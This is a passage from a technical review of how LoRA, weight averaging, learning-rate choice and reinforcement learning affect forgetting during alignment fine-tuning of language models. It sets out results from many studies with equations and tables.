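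Biderman and colleagues also used the code instructions to compare LoRA with two standard ways of restraining training: weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and attention dropout, which randomly disables parts of the attention computation. With either method, the model learned and forgot about as much as with ordinary full fine-tuning, except that weight decay made both learning and forgetting worse in the longest runs. LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as either and forgot less. It also preserved more variety. In 50 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the LoRA model produced more distinct programs than the fully fine-tuned model, though fewer than the base model. The count is crude, because two programs that differ by a single space count as distinct. Alignment fine-tuning also tends to reduce variety, so the effect would be welcome there.

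LoRA may have learned less because full fine-tuning makes high-rank updates. Biderman and colleagues calculated the rank needed to account for 90% of the variance in the update Δ from fully fine-tuned code models. Even at the earliest checkpoint, that rank was 10 to 100 times higher than people typically use for LoRA. This doesn't prove that low-rank updates are inadequate. Adding a little random noise to a matrix also produces a high-rank change, as their own simulation shows, and they concede that a good low-rank solution may exist even where full fine-tuning doesn't find one.

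### Instruction tuning on mixed data

Biderman and colleagues came closest to studying alignment when they trained Llama-2-7B for up to six epochs on Tülu-v2-mix, a dataset of about 326,000 examples that include conversations, step-by-step reasoning, science and code. They tested the model's conversational ability with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers in 80 two-turn conversations.

On a chat test of 80 conversations, the base model scored 2.74. After two epochs, full fine-tuning reached 5.83 and the three LoRA models scored between 5.60 and 5.79, all within one standard error of full fine-tuning. Even rank 16 therefore appeared to be enough for chat quality, though the test was too small to detect fine differences. Rank 16 did do worse on GSM8K word problems, where it never scored above 0.280 and full fine-tuning reached 0.324.

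Forgetting was mild throughout, and LoRA's advantage appeared only with longer training. After two epochs, full fine-tuning had the best retention score, 0.660, against 0.649 to 0.653 for LoRA. By the sixth epoch it had the worst, 0.621, against 0.657, 0.647 and 0.629 for LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. But full fine-tuning had already reached or come close to its best scores on every test after two epochs, and stopping there would have caused slightly less forgetting than using any of the LoRA models. LoRA helped in this experiment mainly by limiting forgetting when training went on too long.

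### Equal learning, less forgetting

LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning even when it learns the task equally well, contrary to the usual objection that it forgets less only because it learns less. The code instructions already provide one example, and Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for a more general one in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019 that fills in missing words, on six text-classification tasks. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached equivalent accuracy. They then measured how well each model still predicted a sample of its pretraining text, and the fully fine-tuned models had lost more. They conclude that LoRA's lower forgetting is a property of the method rather than a result of a poorer fit.

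This slightly overstates the evidence. Accuracy on a classification task can stop rising while the weights are still changing, and in the same paper's training runs, forgetting kept growing after test accuracy had levelled off. Two models with equal accuracy may therefore have changed by very different amounts after learning the task. Stopping full fine-tuning earlier might have narrowed the gap, as it did with Tülu-v2-mix.

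### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked at what the two methods do to the weights, and here the picture becomes less flattering to LoRA. Their tool is singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a number σ, called the singular value, and outputs the result along a direction u. The parts with the largest singular values have the most influence on the output. The rank of a matrix is the number of parts with nonzero singular values.

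Full fine-tuning mostly adjusts the parts that are already there. When Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the largest parts of a matrix before and after full fine-tuning, they could match them almost one to one. After LoRA, some of the largest parts had no counterpart in the earlier matrix. They call these intruder dimensions. Formally, a direction in the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every direction in the earlier matrix is below a chosen threshold. (Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles.)

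Llama-2-7B models trained with LoRA at ranks up to at least 256 had intruders among the ten largest singular vectors of each matrix, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did. A LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none either, which suggests that restricting updates to low rank produces them. Intruders develop gradually, and their singular values grow during training.

Models with more intruders tended to forget more, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and lengths, and 0.59 in Llama-2-7B. To test whether intruders cause the forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular value of the largest intruder in each matrix of a finished model. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, cutting these singular values to 30% of their size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%.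 When they instead shrank a neighbouring part that came from the original matrix, forgetting increased.

This is fairly strong evidence of a causal link, and it complicates the claim that a LoRA update needs no repair. The repair closely resembles averaging, except that it shrinks one harmful direction in each matrix and leaves the rest of the update unchanged.

### Why low rank doesn't mean a small update

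LoRA limits the number of directions in which an update can change a weight matrix, but not the update's length. For a given length, a lower rank makes the change along each direction larger. Take a 4096-by-4096 update whose 4,096 singular values all equal 0.01. Its length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 0.64. A rank-16 update of the same length could have 16 singular values of 0.16. Both updates move the weights equally far from the earlier model, but the second acts 16 times as strongly on the few directions it uses. This is roughly how a few new directions can end up with some of the largest singular values in the updated matrix.

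High learning rates make this worse. Shuttleworth and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA to train RoBERTa to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At high learning rates, the LoRA models had many intruder dimensions and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Setting the scaling factor γ to 8 divided by the rank, rather than to 2, gave the same accuracy on the new task but concentrated the update in fewer directions and caused more forgetting.

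Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, studied this question theoretically, using a simplified model of attention in which tokens behave like interacting particles and LoRA is a small disturbance. Their analysis suggests a sharp transition from remembering to forgetting as the disturbance grows, and another as the network gets deeper. In this model, the size of the update matters no matter how low its rank is.

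LoRA also has trouble with repeated fine-tuning. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, each time adding the finished LoRA update to the weights and starting a new one. At every rank, LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, and the lowest ranks forgot fastest, because each task added its own intruder dimensions. They recommend keeping LoRA updates for different tasks separate instead of merging them. That is easy for a company serving many customers with one model, but harder in alignment, where each round of training is supposed to build on the one before. This result should worry anyone who plans to use LoRA for many rounds.

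### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

LoRA now has dozens of variants. Recent studies mostly compare them with one another, but Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) also included full fine-tuning in *PEFT-Arena*. They trained two models on mathematics or medicine and measured retention with tests of instruction following, factual questions and general reasoning.

Supervised training on mathematics produced the familiar trade-off between learning and forgetting in Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. Full fine-tuning raised the mathematics score from 35.3% to 50.6% but lowered the general score from 47.0% to 34.2%. LoRA at rank 8 ended at 42.5% on mathematics and 39.2% on the general score. At rank 16 it ended at 44.9% and 34.9%, a poor trade-off compared with full fine-tuning because the general score was less than one point higher and the mathematics score was almost six points lower.

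Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned, did worse still. It started at 27.8% in mathematics, the subject of the training, and 53.0% on the general tests. Full fine-tuning raised its mathematics score to 33.9% but lowered its general score to 39.8%. LoRA at ranks from 4 to 32 lowered both scores, to between 24.1% and 25.9% in mathematics and between 35.8% and 37.6% on the general tests. At every rank, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

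Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) did best. It multiplies each weight matrix by a kind of rotation instead of adding an update to it, so the singular values don't change. With about as many trainable weights as rank-8 LoRA, it brought Qwen to 46.9% in mathematics and 44.4% on the general tests. Huang and colleagues attribute this to OFT preserving the structure of the original weights.

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, doubt this ranking because *PEFT-Arena* used one learning rate for all the restricted methods in supervised training, and ran each setting only once. Sharing a learning rate is a particularly serious problem for LoRA. Biderman and colleagues found that its best learning rates were about ten times higher than those for full fine-tuning, and that it was more sensitive to a wrong choice. When a LoRA run leaves the model worse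 at mathematics than before, a bad setting seems a more likely cause than low rank.

Li and colleagues therefore tuned the learning rate separately for LoRA, OFT and four other methods, and trained each configuration three times. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples of mathematics or code, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on Wikipedia text. LoRA caused the least forgetting in six of the eight language-model settings and in three of four similar settings with an image generator. OFT had no consistent advantage, and LoRA preserved the singular values nearly as well, although it has no constraint that requires this.

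This is a good result for plain LoRA against its more elaborate variants, but it doesn't show how LoRA compares with full fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues didn't test. The amount of forgetting also varied widely. After training on code, LoRA raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.0016 in Qwen and 0.0107 in Llama. The worst method, PiSSA, which starts its low-rank matrices from the largest parts of W, raised it by 0.0043 and 0.0430. In one setting, with Qwen and the fewest trainable weights, LoRA forgot the most of the six methods. Li and colleagues had picked the learning rate with the best mathematics score. That rate was high, so this result fits the RoBERTa experiments.

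They also tried their own repair, which restored the earlier model's directions for the largest parts of each matrix. This reduced forgetting for all six methods, but it also hurt performance by unpredictable amounts. For LoRA, it lowered mathematics accuracy by one percentage point in Qwen and by 27 in Llama. Shrinking intruders seemed to do very little harm by comparison, though the two interventions are different and nobody has shown that either works on a model trained from human preferences.

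Even a well-configured LoRA run leaves room for improvement. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained Llama-3.2-3B on school word problems with LoRA at rank 16. Its average on the three tests of common sense and school science fell substantially, to 60.9%. Their method, LaLoRA, adds a penalty that holds some LoRA weights in place more firmly than others:

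penalty = λ × the sum over all LoRA weights of (importance) × (change in the weight)²

Here λ sets the overall strength. The importance of a weight is an estimate of how sharply the loss on the old tasks would rise if that weight changed, which Sliwa and colleagues calculate from a few batches of text before training starts. Weights that matter little to the old tasks can move freely. With a strong penalty, the average on the old tests was 64.9% and accuracy on the word problems was 24.0%, compared with 24.8% for plain LoRA. (The paper's text gives 65.9% in one place, but its table and the stated gain of about four points both support 64.9%.)

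Estimating importance helped, but less than the comparison with plain LoRA suggests. A simple penalty that treats all LoRA weights alike kept 65.7% on the old tests when strong, but accuracy on the word problems dropped to 18.4%. A weaker version kept 63.3% with no loss on the word problems, so this much simpler method achieved more than half of LaLoRA's gain in retention. LaLoRA also benefited from estimating importance on data from the same three tests that measured forgetting, although data from just one of them still helped on all three.

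### LoRA in reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence so far comes from supervised training, where every token of every example provides information. Reinforcement learning provides much less, which should suit a method with little capacity. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI developer Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt provides one bit of information, whether the answer was right, the whole run provides about 320,000 bits, while LoRA trains about three million parameters in this model even at rank 1.

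In its experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics, even at rank 1. In supervised training on a later version of the Tülu data, high ranks matched full fine-tuning, but low ranks fell behind once the dataset became too large for them. LoRA had to cover the feed-forward blocks, because applying it to the attention blocks alone gave worse results even with the same number of trainable weights. It also needed a higher learning rate, again about ten times the one for full fine-tuning. On a smaller scale, the *Tina* models were trained by reinforcement learning with LoRA on a model with 1.5 billion weights, and they were competitive with other reasoning models built on the same base.

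If the argument about bits also holds for RLHF, where the reward model gives one score per answer, there is little reason to worry that LoRA learns too little at that stage of alignment. But Thinking Machines measured only learning, and if LoRA matches full fine-tuning on the new task, it could also forget as much.

Huang and colleagues measured both when they compared full fine-tuning with rank-8 LoRA. They trained their two models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The table gives the general scores.

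| Model and subject | Before training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 47.0% | 48.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | 47.0% | 43.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 53.0% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, medicine | 53.0% | 51.8% | 53.5% |

LoRA retained more than full fine-tuning in only one row, by less than two points and in a single run. The type of training made a larger difference. The models lost at most about four points here under full fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, but between 13 and 27 under supervised full fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore left little forgetting for LoRA to prevent.

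Training on human preferences may work differently from training on checkable answers, since a reward model can score long or confident answers above correct ones. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, provide one of the few direct measurements of low-rank updates in preference training. They applied RLHF to an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, using PPO and LoRA at rank 8, and compared the result with a publicly released model that other researchers had trained from the same starting point with full fine-tuning. The two were about equally good at following instructions. The LoRA model won 47.5% of comparisons against an OpenAI model, and the fully fine-tuned model won 46.7%.

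To measure the effect on factual accuracy, Sun and colleagues had each model write biographies of 183 people and checked what share of the individual claims was true. The share was 39.7% before RLHF, 34.5% after full fine-tuning and 39.4% after LoRA, so LoRA removed almost all of the alignment tax on this measure.

Length explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The fully fine-tuned model made about 37 claims per biography and the LoRA model about 27, and fewer claims mean fewer chances for error. By the reported averages, the fully fine-tuned model also produced more true claims per biography, about 13 against 11. However, a second LoRA model, trained without the usual KL penalty, made nearly as many claims as the fully fine-tuned model (34 per biography), and 38.4% of them were true, which is still about four points more accurate. The larger problem is that the fully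 fine-tuned model came from somebody else's training run, with a different number of steps, because Sun and colleagues lacked the hardware to train a matched one.

LoRA also reduced forgetting when Lin and colleagues compared it with averaging. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) makes a similar claim about safety, which it treats as one more specialised domain. It argues that LoRA trained only on safety data balances safety and general ability better than full fine-tuning, both in supervised training on refusals and in DPO.

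The second model that Sun and colleagues trained is also a test of whether LoRA can replace the KL penalty. Removing the penalty did not harm the win rate, which was 48.2%, and they suggest that LoRA restrains the model enough by itself. Their measurements only partly support this. The answers stayed good, but by the end of training the model's output probabilities had drifted about six times as far from the starting model's as they did with the standard penalty, so LoRA was clearly not keeping them close. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, also removed the penalty, in short runs on reasoning tasks with models of one to three billion weights. Accuracy held up there too, and the outputs drifted further at higher ranks.

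## The case that both remedies only limit how far the weights move

Sceptics accept that weight averaging and LoRA reduce forgetting, but they doubt that either does more than limit how far the weights move. A model whose weights stay near their earlier values will keep more of its old abilities and learn less of the new behaviour, whatever method keeps them there. If the sceptics are right, a developer could do just as well by stopping training early or lowering the learning rate.

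### Forgetting as distance and curvature

The sceptical argument rests on an approximation that Watts and colleagues use to connect forgetting with the shape of the pretraining loss. Let L be the pretraining loss and θ the weights of the base model. For a small update Δ,

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss along each weight. H, the Hessian, is a square table of second derivatives, which shows how quickly those slopes change. Long pretraining brings the base model close to a minimum of the loss, where the slopes are nearly zero, so the middle term almost disappears. The rise in loss that remains is the forgetting:

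forgetting ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ = ½ × (length of Δ)² × (curvature along Δ)

Doubling the length of the update in the same direction quadruples the forgetting. The curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards in the direction of the update, and it can differ enormously between directions.

Watts and colleagues warn that the approximation holds only for small updates. For larger ones, the loss may rise much faster than the curvature at the starting point suggests. The argument is also weaker when the earlier model is already an assistant. Instruction tuning has moved that model away from the minimum of the pretraining loss, so its slopes may no longer be close to zero, and some further updates could lower that loss.

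### Why a shortened update looks good

Now assume that the loss on the new task is quadratic too, with its minimum at the fully fine-tuned weights. At mixing coefficient α, the averaged weights still have a fraction 1 − α of the distance to go. The remaining loss is (1 − α)² of what fine-tuning removed, so the average keeps

1 − (1 − α)² = 2α − α²

of the gain on the new task. Forgetting grows with the squared length of the update, so the average keeps α² of it.

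| α | Share of the gain kept | Share of the forgetting kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 4% |

The halfway point keeps three quarters of the gain and only a quarter of the forgetting. When plotted, these numbers give a curve well above the straight line between the two models, and advocates of averaging cite this kind of curve as evidence. But the calculation relies only on the fact that averaging shortens Δ, so any other method that stopped partway along the same line would get the same curve.

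The straight line is therefore too easy a standard, and averaging has to beat other ways of shortening the update. The percentages in the table also refer to losses, and accuracy or win rate can respond differently, for example by staying flat until the loss crosses some threshold.

### Choosing the right directions

A remedy could do better than shortening the whole update. For example, a model might have only two weights, x and y, and fine-tuning might raise both by 1, so Δ = (1, 1). The new task depends mostly on x, with a curvature of 1 along x and 0.1 along y, and the old task has these two curvatures reversed. Full fine-tuning then gains ½(1 + 0.1) = 0.55 on the new task and loses ½(0.1 + 1) = 0.55 on the old one.

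| Part of the update kept | Gain | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Half of each change (α = 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Only the change in x | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Only the change in y | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Keeping only the change in x gains 0.50 and forgets 0.05. Averaging would need an α of about 0.70 to gain as much, and it would forget 0.27. Keeping only the change in y is far worse than averaging, even though it restricts the update just as much. A remedy therefore does better than simply shortening the update only if it keeps the right directions.

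Averaging with a single α doesn't select any directions for the weights to move in, and LoRA selects them only for the new task. LoRA's selection would work well in this example because the old task happens to depend very little on x, but it would work badly if both tasks depended mostly on x.

Early stopping selects directions in much the same way. Plain gradient descent moves fastest where the new task's loss is most curved, so it changes x well before y. If training stops when x has covered 86% of its distance and y has covered 18%, the gain is 0.51 and the forgetting is 0.05. Averaging to the same gain would cause forgetting of 0.29. If the old task's two curvatures are swapped, so that both tasks depend mostly on x, the same early stop causes forgetting of 0.38, while the figure for averaging remains 0.29.

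So even in a model with two weights, the better way to shorten the update depends on how the two tasks overlap, which a developer rarely knows. (The optimisers that train language models rescale the step for each weight, which makes early stopping less selective than it is here.)

### A test on finished assistants

Thede and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence for the sceptics. Their CapTrack suite adapts 28 existing benchmarks to measure what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, such as refusing or writing at length, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. They report each result as a percentage change from the original model. They took seven models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 4 and 80 billion weights, and trained them further on legal or medical material. Half of the 60,000 instruction-tuning examples and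 40% of the 126,000 DPO preference pairs came from the field being taught.

Instruction tuning caused much more forgetting than DPO. To check whether the data explained this, Thede and colleagues matched the number of examples, the mix of subjects, the learning rate and the batch size. Average scores still fell by 12.66% after instruction tuning but only 2.71% after DPO. They suggest that DPO is gentler because it compares the model with a frozen copy of its starting point, which would make it another way of limiting how far the weights move.

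But matching the training conditions doesn't guarantee that both methods learned the same amount. In the main experiments, DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by 15.4%, compared with 9.6% for instruction tuning. So at least in that model, learning less can't explain why DPO forgot less.

Thede and colleagues then tested merging and LoRA as remedies for the damage from legal instruction tuning in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. For merging, they used TIES to discard all but the largest tenth of the changes in Δ before combining the fine-tuned model with the original. Giving the original model more weight in the merge or lowering the LoRA rank reduced forgetting, but also reduced performance on legal tasks.

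Further runs with Llama showed the same pattern. Plain linear averaging and DARE, which drops a random selection of the changes, had the same trade-off as TIES, though the curves differed in slope and shape. Raising LoRA's learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ improved legal performance and increased forgetting, much as raising its rank did. Thede and colleagues conclude that merging and LoRA act as global restraints that cannot separate adaptation from forgetting.

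Changing the data did not reliably reduce forgetting either. Models trained on an equally large sample of general instructions from Tülu 3, instead of the legal mixture, forgot less in some areas and more in others. This fits the sceptical view that forgetting comes from further training itself rather than from the switch to law.

These results show that both remedies reduce learning as well as forgetting, but they don't show that simpler remedies would do as well. Every method trades learning against forgetting, but one can still forget less than another at every level of learning. To test for this, Thede and colleagues would have needed comparable learning–forgetting curves for early stopping and for full fine-tuning at lower learning rates, which they did not plot.

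Two of the three models also had very little legal improvement to lose, since full instruction tuning raised the LegalBench score by only 1.2% in Qwen and 1.5% in Gemma. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from Llama, which improved by 9.6%. All three were finished chat models, so the test provides little evidence about averaging an assistant with the base model it came from.

Thede and colleagues got somewhat better results when they merged the instruction-tuned Llama with the original and then applied DPO. This recovered some of the lost legal performance while keeping part of the benefit of merging. If that holds in other models, developers who plan to use both may do better to merge after instruction tuning and before DPO.

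### Smaller steps

Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is about the simplest way to limit how far the weights move. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested it on four models with about one billion weights each (Hubble, Gemma 3 and two generations of OLMo). They fine-tuned each model on Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness at a range of learning rates, continuing until it overfitted, which let them compare rates at the same training loss. In these comparisons, the models trained at lower rates did better on six tests of general ability.

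To explain the gap, Rofin and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning rotated the main directions of a model's internal activations. In single training steps, doubling the step size roughly doubled this rotation but less than doubled the fall in loss. Many small steps can therefore reach a given loss with less rotation than a few large ones.

Two models can reach the same training loss after their weights have moved different distances. A run with large steps, for example, may travel much farther before it reaches that loss. The argument that distance can't simply account for the difference in forgetting relies on equal loss as a measure of equal distance, so the result remains compatible with the view that both remedies only limit how far the weights move.

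Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that doesn't harm performance on the new task. They can't determine that rate from their experiments, which compared training losses rather than performance on new prompts. Lowering the rate too far can greatly reduce performance on the new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) cut the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ in supervised training. The models forgot less, but they didn't reach the same accuracy on the target task even with more passes through the data.

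A lower learning rate doesn't always reduce forgetting. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports short supervised runs on reasoning examples with Qwen3-14B-Base. The base model scored 64.2% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. One epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ lowered this to 54.3%, and one epoch at a fifth of that rate lowered it to 40.5%. The model trained at the lower rate also learned less, scoring 28.7% on competition mathematics, compared with 44.3% at the higher rate. A second epoch at the lower rate raised the mathematics score to 39.0% but hardly changed the IFEval score.

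Perhaps the slower run stopped partway through a change of style, when the model had lost its old way of answering but hadn't yet mastered the new one. Whatever the reason, forgetting doesn't always grow steadily with the strength of training, although the quadratic model implies that it does.

A developer can also restrain the model's outputs instead of its weights. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) proposes Anchored Learning, which keeps the outputs close to a reference that moves as training proceeds. In tests on two assistants with three billion weights, ordinary supervised training scored highest on the new tasks but severely damaged general ability. Anchored Learning kept general ability near its starting level and still improved strongly on the new tasks. It also preserved more general ability than a gentler version of supervised training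 that did about as well on the new task.

### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning is on-policy when the model trains on answers it has just written. Huang and colleagues found that choosing on-policy reinforcement learning over supervised training can affect forgetting more than choosing LoRA over full fine-tuning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised training at equal success on the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, tried many settings for each method, and plotted the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning improved the model on the new tasks while barely changing its scores on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised training reached similar accuracy only with substantial forgetting,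 especially in mathematics.

Suppose any even digit is a correct answer, and the model gives 4 a probability of 50%, 8 a probability of 20% and the wrong answer 7 a probability of 30%. Dropping the 7 and rescaling the rest gives 71% for 4 and 29% for 8. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that produce only correct answers, this one is closest to the original in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here the divergence is 0.36. A supervised example might instead teach the model to answer 8 every time, which is also always correct but has a divergence of 1.61.

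One experiment tested this explanation on a small network that learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. It measured forgetting with pictures of clothing that the network had already learned to classify. When the supervised labels were chosen to stay as close as possible to the network's original answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old one. The choice of training answers therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

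Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen assistants of up to eight billion weights. The table shows some of their results, in percentage points. The loss is the average fall in scores on the other tests, which covered mathematics, safety and the tasks the model was not being trained on. A negative loss means those scores rose.

| Model and target task | Supervised: gain, loss | Reinforcement learning: gain, loss |
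|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction following | 25.2, 27.8 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general knowledge | 9.4, 14.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction following | 24.2, 5.6 | 17.0, 0.2 |

On instruction following, the task closest to alignment, reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised training but also learned less. The comparison favours reinforcement learning less than it seems to, especially for Qwen, where supervised training lost only 5.6 points and gained seven points more than reinforcement learning did.

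Chen and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning without the KL penalty. The trade-off stayed about the same, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. The penalty therefore explains little of the advantage.

Training a model on answers it wrote earlier is also not enough to prevent forgetting. When Chen and colleagues collected correct answers from the starting model once and used them for supervised training, the model still forgot a great deal. When they had the model write new answers at the start of every epoch, it matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised training with little or no forgetting. This takes less compute than generating new answers at every step, so it could be a practical alternative to both averaging and LoRA.

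Other studies disagree about why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) found that supervised training cut a model's MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while reinforcement learning preserved its general abilities. The paper attributes the difference to the way the algorithm weights good and bad answers. But Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each tried simpler algorithms without that weighting and found similarly low forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why imitating even correct answers can do harm: the model also learns their style, which can change how it answers other questions. The proof covers only a linear model that outputs a single token.

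Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it may not carry over to RLHF. Lin and colleagues had their model write new answers in each of ten rounds, which is close to what Chen and colleagues recommend, but the alignment tax still grew with the reward.

Thede and colleagues also tried GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in most of these studies, with a learned reward for legal answers. Average scores fell by about 4%, roughly the same as with DPO, which doesn't use new answers from the model. Llama's scores for following instructions and keeping to formats fell by more than that. On-policy training therefore had no obvious advantage when the reward was learned.

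### Distance in the weights or in the outputs

Reinforcement learning also tends to change the weights less than supervised training does, which fits the sceptical view. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, measured the length of the update after training on mathematics. The length was 6.5 for supervised training, 2.36 for supervised training on the model's own correct answers and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) also found that supervised training changed every layer more than reinforcement learning did.

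But the length of the update predicts forgetting rather poorly. In their experiment with digits, Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve relating forgetting to each of several measures of change. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve explains.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the outputs on the new task | 0.96 |
| Weight change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
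| Weight change, spectral norm (largest effect in any direction) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

Large changes to the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes did. The importance-weighted measure is the closest to ½ΔᵀHΔ, because it gives more weight to changes that the old task is sensitive to. An R² of only 0.58 suggests that the quadratic approximation, or at least this estimate of it, is poor at the distances the network moved. The network had only three layers and classified digits, so the result may not carry over to language models.

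Sceptics could respond by measuring distance in the outputs instead of the weights. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, KL divergence on the new task had an R² of 0.71, still a fairly strong relationship. But the relationship didn't always hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments. An explanation based on output distance also fits poorly with Sun and colleagues' LoRA models, where removing the KL penalty let the outputs drift much further but hardly changed factual accuracy.

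Direction matters too, as the example with two weights suggests. In *Geometry Conflict*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on several tasks in a row and measured how much the models forgot of the earlier tasks. The length of the update had a rank correlation of 0.48 with forgetting. A measure of how well the directions of the new updates fitted the changes already in the model did somewhat better, at 0.59. The larger models accounted for this advantage, as the measure's correlation with forgetting was 0.86 at 14 billion weights and only 0.16 at 0.6 billion.

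Ren and colleagues found that merging a supervised model with a model for another task noticeably damaged its performance, while adding random noise of the same length to its weights had almost no effect. Watts and colleagues' formula can account for this difference. If the loss is nearly flat in most directions in a large model's weight space, a random change lies mostly along flat directions, whereas fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that affect the outputs.

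The claim that forgetting depends only on how far the weights move is therefore wrong, and the sceptics' own formula contradicts it. The old task's curvature also matters. The sceptics can still argue, more modestly, that neither averaging with a single α nor ordinary LoRA takes this curvature into account, so neither has a built-in reason to beat a simpler restraint.

### What a shorter move can't explain

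Defenders of averaging can point to averaged models that score higher than both originals on the same test. Under the quadratic model, this can't happen for either of the two losses it describes, because the base model already has the lowest pretraining loss and the fine-tuned model has the lowest loss on the new task.

A broad exam measures neither of these losses, though. A high score may require both the base model's knowledge and the assistant's answering habits. If so, the weights that score best could easily lie between the two models. Sceptics can then argue that alignment training went past those weights, and that a shorter run would have stopped closer to them. Hu and colleagues worked only with finished models, so their results can't rule this out.

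Lin and colleagues' results are harder for sceptics to explain, particularly the finding that averaging only the lowest layers raised the reward. Stopping the alignment run early lowered the reward, so averaging those layers seems to have moved the weights in a better direction, as keeping only the change in x did in the example.

The best comparable evidence for LoRA is Biderman and colleagues' experiment with code instructions, where stopping full fine-tuning early did not close the gap in forgetting between the two methods. Rofin and colleagues' results at equal training loss suggest that a lower learning rate might have closed it, but Biderman and colleagues tuned the rate for each method instead of plotting the tradeoff between learning and forgetting across many rates. Until someone does that with alignment data, LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate will remain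 uncertain.

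## When averaging fails, and how much alignment it undoes

Some averaged models are much worse than both of the models they combine, and write text that repeats a phrase without ever reaching an answer. This can't happen under the quadratic model behind the sceptical argument, because in a bowl-shaped loss no point on the straight line between two models has a higher loss than the worse of the two. Even successful averages lose part of what was learned in alignment fine-tuning, often more than the quadratic model predicts.

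### What the two models need to have in common

Averaging works only if the loss stays low along the whole straight line between the two sets of weights. This property is called linear mode connectivity. The usual measure of its absence is the barrier, the largest amount by which an average's loss exceeds the same mixture of its parents' losses:

barrier = the maximum over α of: loss(average at α) − [(1 − α) × loss(earlier model) + α × loss(fine-tuned model)]

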